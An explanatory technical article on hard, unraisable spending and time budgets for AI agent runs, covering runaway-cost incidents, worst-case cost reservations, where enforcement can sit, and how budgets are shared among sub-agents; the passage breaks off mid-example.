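# Fixed budgets for AI tasks: hard limits that cannot be raised during a run

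## What a fixed budget is and what problem it addresses

A fixed budget is a limit on what an artificial intelligence (AI) agent may use while it works on one task. Someone sets the limit before the work starts, ordinary software enforces it, and nobody can raise it until the task ends. It can cover money, time, purchases or access to particular tools. Fixed budgets matter most to companies that leave agents working unattended, because an agent that has gone wrong usually keeps spending, and the company may not notice until the invoice arrives.

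### How an agent runs up a bill

An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps. The model only produces text, and the ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else. The harness sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, such as a search engine or a file editor. The model responds with a request to use one of them. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back to the model for its next request. This continues until the model responds that the work is finished or something outside the loop stops it. A run is one execution of a task, from the first model call to the last, including the work of any sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of the task. The operator is the person or organisation that launches the run and is responsible for it.

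Providers charge for model use by the token, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. They charge for both input and output, so each call costs more than the one before as the transcript grows. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, *n* calls send in a total of 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, which is 110,000 after ten calls and about 10 million after a hundred, so ten times the steps cost about ninety times as much. Discounts for repeated text and harnesses that trim the transcript reduce this effect, but long runs still tend to cost more per step than short ones.

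Nothing in the loop limits the total cost. A single call has a rough maximum cost, because the model's input length is limited and the operator can usually cap the length of the reply. But the number of calls has no maximum, and it depends on how the model responds to each result, which nobody knows beforehand. The harness also can't easily distinguish an agent that is retrying a hopeless step from one that is making progress.

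### What makes a budget fixed

A fixed budget has two properties. First, it is a hard limit, meaning that software outside the model enforces it whether or not the agent cooperates. The harness, or a service it depends on, tracks usage and refuses further calls once the money or time has run out, though actual use may slightly exceed the limit (this excess is called overshoot). Second, nobody can raise the limit during the run. The operator can cancel the run early or plan a larger budget for the next one, but cannot add to the current run's budget.

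Many so-called budgets lack one or both of these properties. A spending alert sends a message but doesn't stop the run, and the message may come late. On Amazon's cloud, according to InfoQ (2026), the activity log records a model call within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later. Customers can also attach automatic actions to a budget, but those wait for the next refresh of the figures. An engineer cited by InfoQ estimated that someone with a stolen key could spend for hours before the block took effect, long enough to account for the entire $14,000 at issue in that discussion.

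An advisory budget is a figure in the model's instructions, with a request to respect it. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites TALE, a method that gives models a token budget for their reasoning, which cut token use by 68 percent with a loss of less than 5 percent in accuracy. The paper also reports that TALE's developers found models often exceeded tight budgets. An advisory budget therefore lowers typical spending but doesn't limit how much a run can cost.

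Some hard limits can be raised, as in products that pause at the limit and let the user add more. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) describes an extreme case in which nobody had to decide on the increase. Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing firm Maxio, gave an agent a prepaid wallet of tokens that charged a card another $1,000 whenever the balance reached zero. The agent went through $1,000 over a weekend, the wallet refilled, and Jenkins found out while at dinner. He did not much mind because he thought the efficiency was worth an occasional surprise, which is reasonable at that scale. But the $1,000 balance only determined when the card would next be charged, so it did not limit total spending.

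### What the limit covers

An operator can limit money, compute or time, actions, and permissions. Take an agent that has to review one proposed change to a program's code. Its budget might look like this:

| What the budget limits | Amount for this one task |
|---|---|
| Money | $5.00 |
| Compute and time | 100,000 tokens; 30 minutes |
| Actions | 50 calls to outside services; 10 rounds of the loop |
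| Permissions | May read the code and post comments; may not change the code or pay for anything |

The dollars, tokens, calls and rounds are sample values from Ye and Tan; the half hour and the permissions were added for this example. In their scheme the run may continue only while *c*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every resource *i*, where *b*ᵢ is the budget for that resource and *c*ᵢ(*t*) is the amount used by time *t*. Running out of one resource therefore ends the run, even if the others are nearly untouched. If the reviewer's transcript grows by 2,000 tokens a step, it will have sent in 90,000 tokens after nine calls, and a tenth would exceed the token budget. At $5 per million tokens, the nine calls will have cost 45 cents.

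Unlike the other items in a budget, permissions aren't used up. Fixing them means that the agent gets no new tools or wider access during the run. Ye and Tan give the example of an agent assigned to data analysis, which cannot call a payment service even if a connection to it exists.

Computer scientists already use the term "contract algorithm" for an algorithm that receives its computation budget before it starts, whereas an "anytime algorithm" must be ready to be interrupted at any moment. Ye and Tan want to turn agents into contract algorithms, arguing that a program that knows its budget can decide in advance how to divide it across the work.

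### Runs that nobody stopped

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning on cost, from 21 open-source agent frameworks and related projects between 2023 and April 2026. Khan began with projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars, a measure of popularity, and either offered some budget setting or already had a complaint about runaway cost. Searching their fault reports for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop" produced 167 candidates, of which Khan kept 110: the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that the projects' maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature that did not exist, and 5 borderline cases.

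A second rater, who had not seen the original labels, then sorted the same reports. The two raters agreed 89 percent of the time, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.837, which is good (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). However, the kappa supports the figure of 63 only indirectly, because the raters sorted reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' remarks and feature requests, while the 63 comes from a separate, coarser grouping. Khan also warns that unfixed bugs and requests for missing features were the hardest to tell apart.

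This evidence doesn't show how often agents overrun, because Khan chose projects partly because they had cost complaints and included no closed products, such as the programming tool Cursor. Khan acknowledges this and claims only that the failure recurs in software that separate teams developed. As a check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost and found candidate cases in 12 of them. A single rater judged these cases, mostly from a title and a first comment.

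One user reported losing about $2,150, the largest loss in the catalogue. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Retry loops, in which an agent repeats a failing step, are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 reports, although the two raters agreed only moderately about causes (kappa = 0.44). Maintainers who fixed such faults often did so within a day or two. Khan found no case in which a fix arrived before a user had paid for the fault, but this partly reflects how the cases were collected, since people rarely report a fault that hasn't cost them money.

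For larger sums, the evidence consists of individual anecdotes. Ye and Tan open with a four-agent research system that an engineering team deployed in late 2025. Two of the agents were stuck in a loop of clarification requests for eleven days, until the team received an invoice for $47,000, or about $4,300 a day. The system had no budget limit, stop condition or live cost monitoring. Ye and Tan take the story from an earlier account and don't name the team or the provider, so it is more useful as an illustration than as data.

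An accounting agent spent a similar sum in under an hour. The case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report that the security firm and its parent Google Cloud published in September. Pogorelec (2026) brought it to the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retold it at length in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. According to Churchill, an unnamed global financial-services company had set the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent came upon a corrupted null value, a field that should have been empty. Its formatting tool failed on the record, and the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction. It made more than 15,000 expensive calls and ran up a bill of about $50,000, with no attacker involved.

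That works out at roughly $3.30 a call. A hard limit of $500 would have ended the run after about 150 calls, within the first minute if the calls were evenly spaced. An alert would have been little use, as Churchill points out, because a run this fast may be over before anyone reads the message. The agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, and its loop also disrupted live transactions. A spending limit would have shortened the disruption, but to prevent it, the company would have had to withhold write access.

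Some ways to prevent these losses were already common. Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks and found that all of them let developers cap the number of rounds and set a timeout, while none had what they count as a cost budget. A budget would not have fixed the faults behind these losses, and Khan says plainly that a cap only limits the bill of an agent that never halts. Nobody was watching either loop, so nobody could have approved an increase, and any hard limit would have stopped both. These cases are a good argument for enforcing limits in software, but whether the operator should also be unable to raise them has to be decided on other grounds.

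### Telescript's permits

Limits of this kind are older than language models. In the first half of the 1990s, General Magic developed Telescript, a programming language for agents that moved from one computer to another. These agents were programs with no AI model. A user's agent might travel to a ticket seller's computer, buy theatre seats and return. White (1996), in *Mobile Agent White Paper*, explains that each agent carried a permit. The permit could grant the right to perform a certain instruction, such as creating further agents. It could also set a maximum lifetime in seconds, a maximum size in bytes, and a maximum amount of computation, which White calls the agent's allowance. White gives a reason for permits that still applies, which is that agents usually work unattended on servers, where their owners are less likely to notice what they do wrong.

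If an agent tried an instruction that its permit did not grant, the system blocked it and the agent carried on, but if the agent tried to exceed one of the quantities, the system destroyed the agent. According to General Magic's *Telescript Language Reference* (1995), the engine, the program that ran the agents, raised an error called Permit Exhausted in the agent's active code, then isolated the agent and destroyed it. Meanwhile, objects that the agent was using but did not own drew on their owners' permits for the resources to return to a consistent state.

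A well-written agent planned for its limits. White's sample program, a shopping agent, uses a temporary permit to restrict itself to 90 percent of its time and computation, keeping the other 10 percent for the journey home. An agent that breaks a temporary permit is notified instead of destroyed.

The agent could not enlarge its own permit. White writes that an agent can discern its capabilities "but cannot increase them", and an agent that created others had to share its allowance with them. An agent's limits could still change as it travelled, because its owner, the place it was visiting and the wider region around that place could each assign it a permit, and it could do only what all three allowed. It could gain some room by leaving a strict place for a lenient one, but never beyond what its owner's permit granted. White's rule restricts only the agent, while a fixed budget also prevents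 the owner from raising the limit during a run.

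## How spending is counted and stopped

Telescript's engine ran its agents directly, so it could meter them as they worked. A harness usually can't meter a language model this way, because the model runs on a provider's computers and the provider reports the token count only when the reply is complete. But a harness that measures the input and caps the reply can calculate the most a call could cost, and refuse to send it if the budget would not cover that amount. Ye and Tan are therefore too pessimistic when they conclude that software can block further calls but cannot stop a single expensive call from exceeding the budget.

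### Reserving money before each call

A reservation is an amount that the harness sets aside, before it sends a call, to cover the call's highest possible cost. Khan, who wrote a small budgeting library alongside the catalogue of overruns, uses a procedure with six steps:

1. Estimate the worst case, which is the input tokens at the input price plus the longest permitted reply at the output price.
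2. Compare it with what remains of the budget after past spending and any open reservations.
3. If it fits, reserve that amount. If not, refuse the call.
4. Send the call.
5. When the reply arrives, record the actual charge.
6. Release the difference between the reservation and the charge.

Let *B* be the budget, *S* the amount spent so far, *H* the total held in open reservations and *w* the worst case for the next call. The harness sends the call only if *S* + *H* + *w* ≤ *B*, and adds *w* to *H* when it does. When the call ends, the harness subtracts *w* from *H* and adds the actual cost, *c*, to *S*. If *c* never exceeds *w*, then *S* + *H*, and therefore *S*, never exceeds *B*. Khan proves a similar result for an idealised version of the library. The proof mainly assumes that the input estimate is high enough and that the provider respects the maximum reply length, reports usage truthfully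 and doesn't change its prices during the run.

Suppose a run has a budget of $1.00 and has spent $0.90. The next call has 20,000 input tokens at $5 per million, which cost $0.10, and may produce up to 4,000 output tokens at $25 per million, which would cost up to another $0.10. The call could therefore cost $0.20, but only $0.10 remains, so the harness does not send it and the run ends at $0.90. A harness that checks spending only after each call would send it, because $0.90 is below the $1.00 limit. If the reply used all 4,000 tokens, spending would reach $1.10 before the next check.

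TokenOps, an open-source cost-control system from Microsoft, checks the worst-case cost before each call and can shorten the permitted reply instead of halting the run. This wouldn't help in the example, where the input alone uses up the last ten cents. But if the run had spent only $0.85, a reply limit of 2,000 tokens would bring the worst-case cost down to $0.15, and the call would fit within the budget.

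A provider may charge for a call even if it fails. If the connection drops after the harness has sent a request, it may be unclear whether the provider processed it. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a system for running agents that records each such request before sending it. If the system crashes before the outcome is certain, it marks the outcome as unknown, and it must not treat the request as unprocessed or simply resend it. For a budget, the cautious choice is to count the whole reservation as spent, as Khan's library does when a call fails. When a call is retried, the provider may charge for more than one attempt. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) contrasts counting only the attempt that the harness kept with counting every billed request once, and only the second total matches the bill.

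### How far spending passes the limit

Many products skip the reservation and compare spending with the limit only between calls. They need no estimate, but the call that crosses the limit always finishes. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, the documentation for capping agents' spending on its platform, a session with a 50-cent cap can pause at 53 cents. If several agents share the session, each may have one request in progress when the total reaches the cap, and all those requests finish.

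In a logged run on the same platform, Avilla (*Budgets*, 2026) gave a research agent a ten-cent cap, but the session paused only at 12 cents, after 11 tool calls. Ten of these were web searches, apparently started by a single script. At Anthropic's list price of a cent per search, they would account for most of the total, although Avilla describes the cap as counting only model tokens. One model request can therefore start a batch of paid tool calls, and a worst-case estimate that covers only tokens would omit their cost.

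In Ye and Tan's trials of a three-agent research pipeline, the monitor halted one runaway agent in 50 runs. The agent had used 56,000 tokens, 40 percent more than its limit of 40,000.

Two users of Claude Code tested its dollar cap and found larger overruns. A developer who blogs as LinuxJedi set a limit of one cent, asked for a 2,000-word essay on bees and was charged 8.4 cents. The record shows only 48 output tokens but nearly 32,000 input tokens, presumably most of them Claude Code's own instructions and tool descriptions. Almost all of the cost therefore came from the input, which the program could have measured before sending anything.

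In the other test, the cost came from a long reply. In *Why --max-budget-usd Is Not a Hard Cap*, Ozmen reports asking for a 5,000-word essay with a five-cent limit. The model produced 5,446 tokens over about two minutes, and the bill was 15.2 cents. The five-cent limit is less certain than the bill, because the article's web address includes a 152-fold overshoot, which would imply a limit of a tenth of a cent.

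Such large ratios mostly come from tiny limits. According to Claude CLI Mastery, the guide that carries Ozmen's article, spending was 38 to 48 times a $0.001 limit, 1.7 times a $0.01 limit, and roughly equal to limits of $0.10 or more. The overshoot depends on the cost of the last call, not the size of the budget, so a 15-cent call hardly matters against a $5 limit. But at $5 per million tokens, a 200,000-token transcript costs $1 to send before the model produces any output, so a long run can still overshoot by a dollar or more.

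Khan compared reservation with five alternatives, using an agent stuck in a retry loop and a limit of two cents. Three alternatives counted steps, and two tracked dollars after each call. All five overshot the limit in all 30 of their runs, while Khan's library never did. The 30 runs are weak evidence by themselves, because Khan had set the models' randomness close to zero, so each run was nearly a copy of the last. In a further 160 runs at various levels of randomness, the library also never overshot, and it didn't wrongly refuse any calls.

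At a lower limit of about half a cent, spending under the two tools that tracked dollars ended at 105 to 168 percent of the limit, depending on the provider. Under one of the step counters it reached 1,395 percent, because that tool limits the number of calls an agent makes but not the cost of each. Khan's library stayed within the limit, partly by doing very little. It used 12 percent of the budget with an OpenAI model and 34 percent with a Llama model. With an Anthropic model it sent nothing, because the first call's worst-case cost was over the limit.

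### What a reservation costs

The worst-case charge is usually far above the actual one, because most replies are shorter than the maximum and a harness that can't reproduce exactly how a provider divides text into tokens has to overestimate. Khan's default method counts the bytes in the request, which greatly overstates the token count of ordinary English. For Anthropic models it also applies a safety factor of two, because complicated tool descriptions can produce more tokens than the basic estimate (1.88 times as many in the worst case Khan observed).

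Khan puts the default reservation at 4 to 6 times the actual cost. An adaptive estimator, which adjusts to observed usage, reserves a median of about 2.1 times the actual cost. This improvement is smaller than it looks, because the default's median over 5,190 calls was 2.5, although its average was 6.2. Exact counting lowers the ratio to between 1.0 and 1.1, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call while the harness waits for the count.

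A high reservation makes the run stop early, but it doesn't raise the bill, because the harness releases what the call doesn't use. Khan tried the library in a working agent framework with 40 small tasks and a limit of five cents. The run completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents. The average call cost about 0.18 cents, but the library reserved about 1.04 cents per call, 5.64 times the actual cost. The remaining 0.96 cents was too little to reserve for another call, although it would have paid for five at the average price.

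A run can end with almost one full reservation unspent. This is a small loss in a large budget but can make a very small budget useless. Operators who prepay also need enough credit to cover the reservations as well as the eventual charges. Khan calculates that 1,000 sessions a day, averaging $0.50 each, would tie up $3,000 a day under the default estimator.

The choice therefore depends on how much an overrun would matter. If going a few cents over a $5 limit is acceptable, a check between calls is simpler and lets the run use the whole budget. A reservation is better when the limit has to hold exactly, or when one call could use a large share of the budget. Operators can also set the enforced limit slightly below the amount they are willing to spend, to leave room for the last call.

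### When the count is wrong

Reservation works only if the actual cost stays below the estimated worst case. Reasoning models can exceed that estimate because they produce hidden text while working on a problem, and providers charge for those tokens. According to Khan, the hidden tokens can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible reply, and with some models the usual limit on reply length doesn't cover them. For those models, a reservation based on that limit can be far too small.

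The remedy is a separate limit on reasoning, enforced by the provider. If a provider allows at most 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million, the harness can add about 1.5 cents to the reservation for each call. This restores the guarantee but raises the reservation even further above the typical cost. Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on work that used extended reasoning.

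Errors in the provider's usage reports are harder to detect, because the harness uses those reports to record each charge. Khan cites four fault reports from one agent framework in which usage figures were missing or wrong, and simulates the consequences. When the provider reported half of the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions overshot, and spending across all sessions averaged 13.9 percent over the limit. When it reported a fifth, every session overshot, by 138 percent on average. Checking the ledger (the run's record of its spending) against the provider's bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23 percent. But this requires billing data that arrives within minutes, which some operators don't have. On Amazon's cloud, for example, the data is delayed by a day.

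Anthropic warns developers that the dollar costs its agent toolkit reports can differ from the bill. The toolkit calculates them on the user's computer, normally from a price list built into the software, so they can be wrong if prices have since changed or the software doesn't recognise a model. When a run crosses its limit, one of the toolkit's usage fields also omits the response that crossed it, although the dollar total includes that response. LinuxJedi's output, for example, shows zero tokens in that field and a charge of 8.4 cents.

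Some models have no known price, for instance because they are new or run on a company's private servers. Anthropic's platform will not start a session that has a budget if any agent in the session uses a model without a list price. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, raises an error if the user sets a cost limit without supplying prices, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*.

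Other products let the run continue when a model has no price. In Docker's software for running agents, such a model adds nothing to the total, but the user sees a warning, according to Docker's *Budget*. Pangolin's *Budgets* likewise says that a request has no dollar amount if its model is missing from the price catalogue. A run could spend any amount on an unpriced model without reaching its dollar limit, so refusing to start is the better default for an unattended run. An operator who has to use an unpriced model can limit tokens instead, or enter a deliberately high price.

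*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends that software never show an unknown price as zero. Free models, such as one running on the user's own computer, then need their own label so that nobody mistakes them for unpriced ones.

### Clock time and working time

Clock time covers the whole run, while working time leaves out periods when the agent is waiting. Inspect supports both. Its working time excludes waiting for a free connection, retrying requests the provider rejected, and waiting for a person to approve a tool call. Without these exclusions, delays at a busy provider could use up the time limit of an agent that had barely started, and tests of the same model on different days would be hard to compare.

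Docker counts only working time, because its budgets cover a whole session and clock time would let a budget run out while the user was reading, typing or away. If three agents work side by side for ten minutes, the method Docker describes adds up the lengths of their turns and gives 30 minutes. Anthropic counts overlapping activity once, which would give ten minutes.

Working time can leave out some of what an agent does. For example, processes that the agent left running in the background may continue uncounted while an Inspect run is waiting. UK AISI therefore advises users to set a clock limit as well, such as a maximum of 30 minutes on the clock with ten minutes of working time. Docker checks its time limit only between turns, so a command that hangs can run past it. In its examples, UK AISI also gives each command its own timeout, usually two or three minutes.

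For an unattended run, clock time is the safer limit, because nobody has to judge what counts as waiting. But no time limit controls spending well. The accounting agent ran up its bill of about $50,000 in under an hour, which many operators would consider a reasonable length for a run.

### Where the gate can sit

The software that refuses further work, here called the gate, can sit in four places. Its position determines what it can count.

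| Position | What it can count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent code | Every step, tool call and sub-agent that passes through the harness | The final charge, and other programs that use the same account |
| Gateway | Every model request made with a given key, from any program | Work that the agent does on its own computer, and often which run a request belongs to |
| Provider's platform | Tokens as the provider bills them, including hidden reasoning | Spending with other providers and on the operator's own machines |
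| Operating system | Processor time, memory and network use of every process | Tokens and dollars |

A gate in the agent's own code has access to the most detail about the run. It can refuse a call before sending it, or make the call cheaper. Microsoft's TokenOps puts a gate of this kind around each model call. In 27 trials, it cut the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished within their limit rose from 18 to 26. TokenOps also moves runs to cheaper models and shortens their prompts as they approach the limit, so the saving didn't come from the limit alone. But the gate counts only the calls that pass through it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists as an open problem that model calls made for background checking and memory don't appear in any task's cost.

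A gateway is a server that forwards requests from many programs to model providers. It normally tracks spending by key, the password that identifies a customer or team. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* describes limits for keys, teams, users and individual agent sessions. Programs that share a key also share its limit, so one runaway agent can use up the money meant for the others. Microsoft solves this by attaching an identifier to every call in a run, so that all of them count against the same budget.

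The gateway also needs a reliable record of past spending, which LiteLLM stores in a database. If an operator sets an overall budget without connecting a database, the gateway logs a warning and continues to serve requests past the limit.

Some gateways also make reservations. Hadrian's *Budget Enforcement* describes one that reserves $0.10 for each request by default and corrects the figure afterwards. A flat amount is simple, but a request can cost more than that. In the earlier example, the remaining budget would just cover a ten-cent reservation, so the gateway could send the call and total spending could still reach $1.10.

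A provider has the best information about its own charges and doesn't have to estimate hidden tokens. Khan notes that code on the customer's side cannot bypass the provider's limit. But the limit may not match the invoice. Anthropic measures sessions at list prices, so a customer with a discount reaches the cap before spending the capped amount. A provider also can't add up an agent's spending across several providers. Khan recommends using the provider's limits as an outer boundary, with a separate limit for each run inside it.

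The operating system can limit an agent's use of the computer, although it does not track tokens or prices. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) lists the Linux features that could do this, including control groups, which restrict the processor time, memory and disk activity of a set of processes. The operating system can therefore count background work that a harness misses, and it can enforce limits while a command is still running.

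*AgentCgroup* (2026) applies control groups to individual tool calls. When memory runs short, it first slows the process and then freezes it instead of ending it, which keeps the agent's work in memory. These controls don't limit spending on the model, because a request that costs a dollar uses almost none of the resources of the computer that sends it.

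## One budget shared by many agents

A limit on a run also has to cover the run's sub-agents. If the harness gives every new sub-agent its own copy of the limit, the possible total grows with the number of sub-agents. Ten sub-agents with $5 each can spend $50, and if each starts ten more with $5 each, the run can spend another $500 without any agent going over its limit. To prevent this, Docker makes all agents that use the same named budget draw on a single sum.

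Agents can multiply quickly. Daniel Vaughan's *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) cites a bug report that recorded 632 session loops within one second in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex created 248 sessions over two days and used up a weekly allowance roughly 20 to 50 times faster than a single agent would. A separate $5 limit on each session would have allowed $1,240 in total.

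### Counting the whole run in one place

Microsoft's TokenOps team accidentally duplicated a budget in a test system where one agent searched the web and another summarised the findings. Both agents belonged to one run with a $2 budget, but they ran as separate processes (programs with their own memory), and each process counted its own spending from zero. Each could therefore spend the full $2, so the run could cost $4. The system passed every test because each process added up its own spending correctly.

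The team fixed the bug by moving the count into a shared ledger that both agents read and update. Now, if the research costs $1.90, the summariser starts with ten cents, and the harness blocks its first call if that call could cost more than that.

With a shared ledger, a strict check requires a network request before each call. By default, TokenOps avoids this by reading a local copy of the count and updating the shared one just after the call. The local copy can be out of date when several agents are spending at once, so operators need the strict check if the limit must hold exactly.

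The ledger also has to include the sub-agents' usage. In Anthropic's agent toolkit, one usage field undercounts once an agent starts a sub-agent, and developers have to read a different field to get the total tokens used by the agent and all its sub-agents.

### Dividing a budget into shares

The parent agent can also give each sub-agent a share of its own. Ye and Tan require these shares to satisfy a conservation rule. If the parent's budget is *B*, the reserve it keeps back is *R*, and sub-agent *j* receives *b*ⱼ, then

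*R* + Σ *b*ⱼ ≤ *B*.

The rule applies separately to each resource, and again whenever a sub-agent divides its share among its own sub-agents. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10 to 15 percent for coordination and unexpected resource use. The parent can split the rest equally, in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each part, or according to what the sub-agents request, with a cap on each request.

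Suppose a run has $5.00 and keeps 10 percent in reserve. It divides the other $4.50 among a researcher, an analyst and a writer in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1. The researcher finishes after spending $1.60 of its $2.50, so the unused 90 cents go to the reserve. The analyst then needs 60 cents more than its $1.50 share.

| | At the start | Researcher finished | Analyst's share increased |
|---|---|---|---|
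| Researcher | $2.50 | $1.60 (spent) | $1.60 (spent) |
| Analyst | $1.50 | $1.50 | $2.10 |
| Writer | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Reserve | $0.50 | $1.40 | $0.80 |
| Total | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

The parent's own work also uses up the shared budget. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, add the parent's direct usage to the left side of the rule. Their software checks each plan before making any model call and rejects it if it breaks the rule. A plan can easily leave out the parent's usage, as their example shows. The parent has 30 rounds, 100 calls and 500,000 tokens. Its three sub-agents receive 160,000 tokens between them, which leaves 340,000, but they also receive all 30 rounds and all 100 calls, so under the full rule the parent could not take a single round itself.

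Ye and Tan tested their version on 50 research topics. A researcher, an analyzer and a reporter worked in sequence with at most 100,000 tokens between them, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. The rule held in all 50 trials. This is a modest result, because the software checks the rule when it hands out the shares and only has to add three numbers correctly to satisfy it. The rule also doesn't keep an agent within its share. One trial counted as a success even though it included the agent mentioned earlier, which used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000.

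The quality of the reports varied much less with budgets than without them (a standard deviation of 1.75 against 9.07), but most of the difference came from one disastrous run without a budget. When Ye and Tan excluded that run, the variance with budgets was only 1.4 times lower, which is weak evidence that budgets made the work more consistent.

Software can also divide a budget incorrectly. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with ten tool calls could give a sub-agent minus five and end up with fifteen. The next version required every amount to be zero or more. The library also prevents a parent from giving a sub-agent unlimited use of anything that is limited for the parent.

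### Sub-agents that spend at the same time

Even with an accurate shared ledger, agents can overspend if they check the balance and pay in separate steps. Suppose $1 remains and two sub-agents are each about to make an 80-cent call. Both check the balance before either pays, so both calls go through and the run spends $1.60. Programmers call this a race because the outcome depends on the order of the steps.

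The solution is to make the check and the reservation a single step. A lock does this by letting only one sub-agent at a time use the ledger. The first sub-agent reserves its 80 cents and releases the lock, and the second then finds only 20 cents left. Sub-agents don't have to hold the lock for the whole model call, so they can still work in parallel.

Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents that each tried to make one call. The amounts below are in thousandths of a cent. The harness estimated that each call would cost 31, but the prompt used in most versions actually cost 23.

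| Version | Budget | Calls made | Spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock (Python) | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock (Python) | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock (Rust) | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares (Rust) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares (Rust) | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The careless version went over budget in every trial, while the three careful designs never did, including the one Khan ran at two budgets. The trials were nearly identical, as in Khan's comparison of budget tools, so they show how the race works but not how often it happens in practice. In further tests, the careless version went over only when three calls together exceeded the budget. A developer could therefore run it safely for months and discover the fault only after adding a fourth sub-agent.

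The locked Rust version had zero overruns, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Khan ran it with a much shorter prompt that used one unit per call, so even three calls would have stayed far below 60. However, the lock admitted only one call in each trial, as the Python lock did, which does support the design.

Khan's library prevents the race by using a feature of the programming language Rust, whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. The library defines a budget as a value that the program cannot copy. Splitting a budget produces two smaller ones and uses up the original, and the compiler rejects any later attempt to spend the original. Khan wrote three versions of the careless program in Rust, and the compiler rejected all of them.

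This catches the mistake before the program runs, but it doesn't make the limit any stricter. The locked Python counter also stayed within budget in every trial, and for a single agent a four-line Python counter did as well as the library. The compiler does stop developers from forgetting the lock, which matters most in large programs that many people edit. Few developers can use it at present, since none of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue uses Rust. The compiler's protection also covers only a single process, so it would not have prevented the TokenOps bug.

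### One pot or separate shares

Developers disagree about whether sub-agents should share one budget or have their own. Docker, Anthropic and Codex use a shared budget. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, advises a separate budget for each agent because research agents usually cost more than formatting agents. Warlock.js' *Recipe — Research with sub-agents* also recommends separate limits, so that one sub-agent stuck in a loop can't use up the money for the whole report.

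A shared budget lets money go wherever the work turns out to be, but agents that ask first get it first. When Khan ran four sub-agents on one five-cent budget, they completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. Together they spent four cents, within the limit, but nobody had decided that the first sub-agent's work deserved over five times as many calls as the last one's.

When the harness checks a shared budget only between calls, the possible overshoot also grows with the number of active sub-agents. Daniel Vaughan estimates that ten Codex sub-agents with 2,000-token replies could exceed the limit by 20,000 tokens. The true figure could be higher because Codex also counts input tokens, by default at a tenth of their number. If each sub-agent also sent 50,000 tokens of new input, the overshoot would be 70,000 tokens.

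Separate shares protect each sub-agent from the others but leave part of the budget unusable. In Khan's race experiment, a single pot of 60 units covered a call, but no call could be made when the pot was split into three shares of 20. The problem gets worse when the number of sub-agents isn't known in advance, because the harness has to reserve budget for sub-agents that may never start.

How much this matters depends on how well someone can predict the costs. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, divided a budget among the four phases of a programming task: planning, breaking the task down, writing the code and refining it. For each phase *i*, a model estimated how many tokens would reach 50 and 90 percent of the achievable quality. The software fitted a curve to those estimates,

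*q*ᵢ(*x*) = *a*ᵢ(1 − e^(−*r*ᵢ*x*)),

where *x* is the money spent, *a*ᵢ is the most the phase can contribute and *r*ᵢ is how quickly it gets there. In the simplest version, the software then chose shares so that one more cent would add the same amount of quality in every phase that received money. A phase received nothing if even its first cent would have added less than that.

On 150 programming tasks, with half the system's usual spending, the better of two versions of this method kept 94.4 percent of the original quality, compared with 88.1 percent when a model chose the shares directly. The best division also varied by task. The method gave refinement a larger share in programming but chose nearly equal shares for answering questions, where a plain equal split did about as well. These results probably overstate how well fixed shares work, because Hamri and Talgam-Cohen selected programming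 tasks whose costs were fairly stable from run to run.

An operator can combine the two approaches by capping each sub-agent and the whole run, and charging every call to both limits. In a $5 run, three sub-agents could each have a cap of $2. The caps add up to $6, which would break the conservation rule if they were shares, but the shared ledger still stops the run at $5. A stuck sub-agent can waste at most $2, leaving at least $3 for the others.

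Docker supports this arrangement, but the whole run stops when any of its budgets runs out. When one sub-agent reaches its cap, the remaining money is saved, but the other sub-agents can't finish. When the parts of the work are independent, it is better for the harness to stop only the sub-agent that reached its cap.

### Moving money during a run

Money can move between sub-agents under a fixed budget, because the limit applies to the run's total. Each transfer must subtract from one place exactly what it adds to another. Starting a new run to get a fresh budget is different, since that adds money. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that treats a sub-agent's budget as a loan from its parent. The harness rejects any loan larger than what the parent has left, and returns the loan when the sub-agent retires.

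Returning money is risky when nobody knows whether the sub-agent has spent it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget of two payments, one for each of two workers:

1. Worker B makes its payment.
2. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The parent waits, assumes that A has failed and takes back A's payment.
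4. The parent gives that payment to B, which uses it.
5. A's original request goes through.

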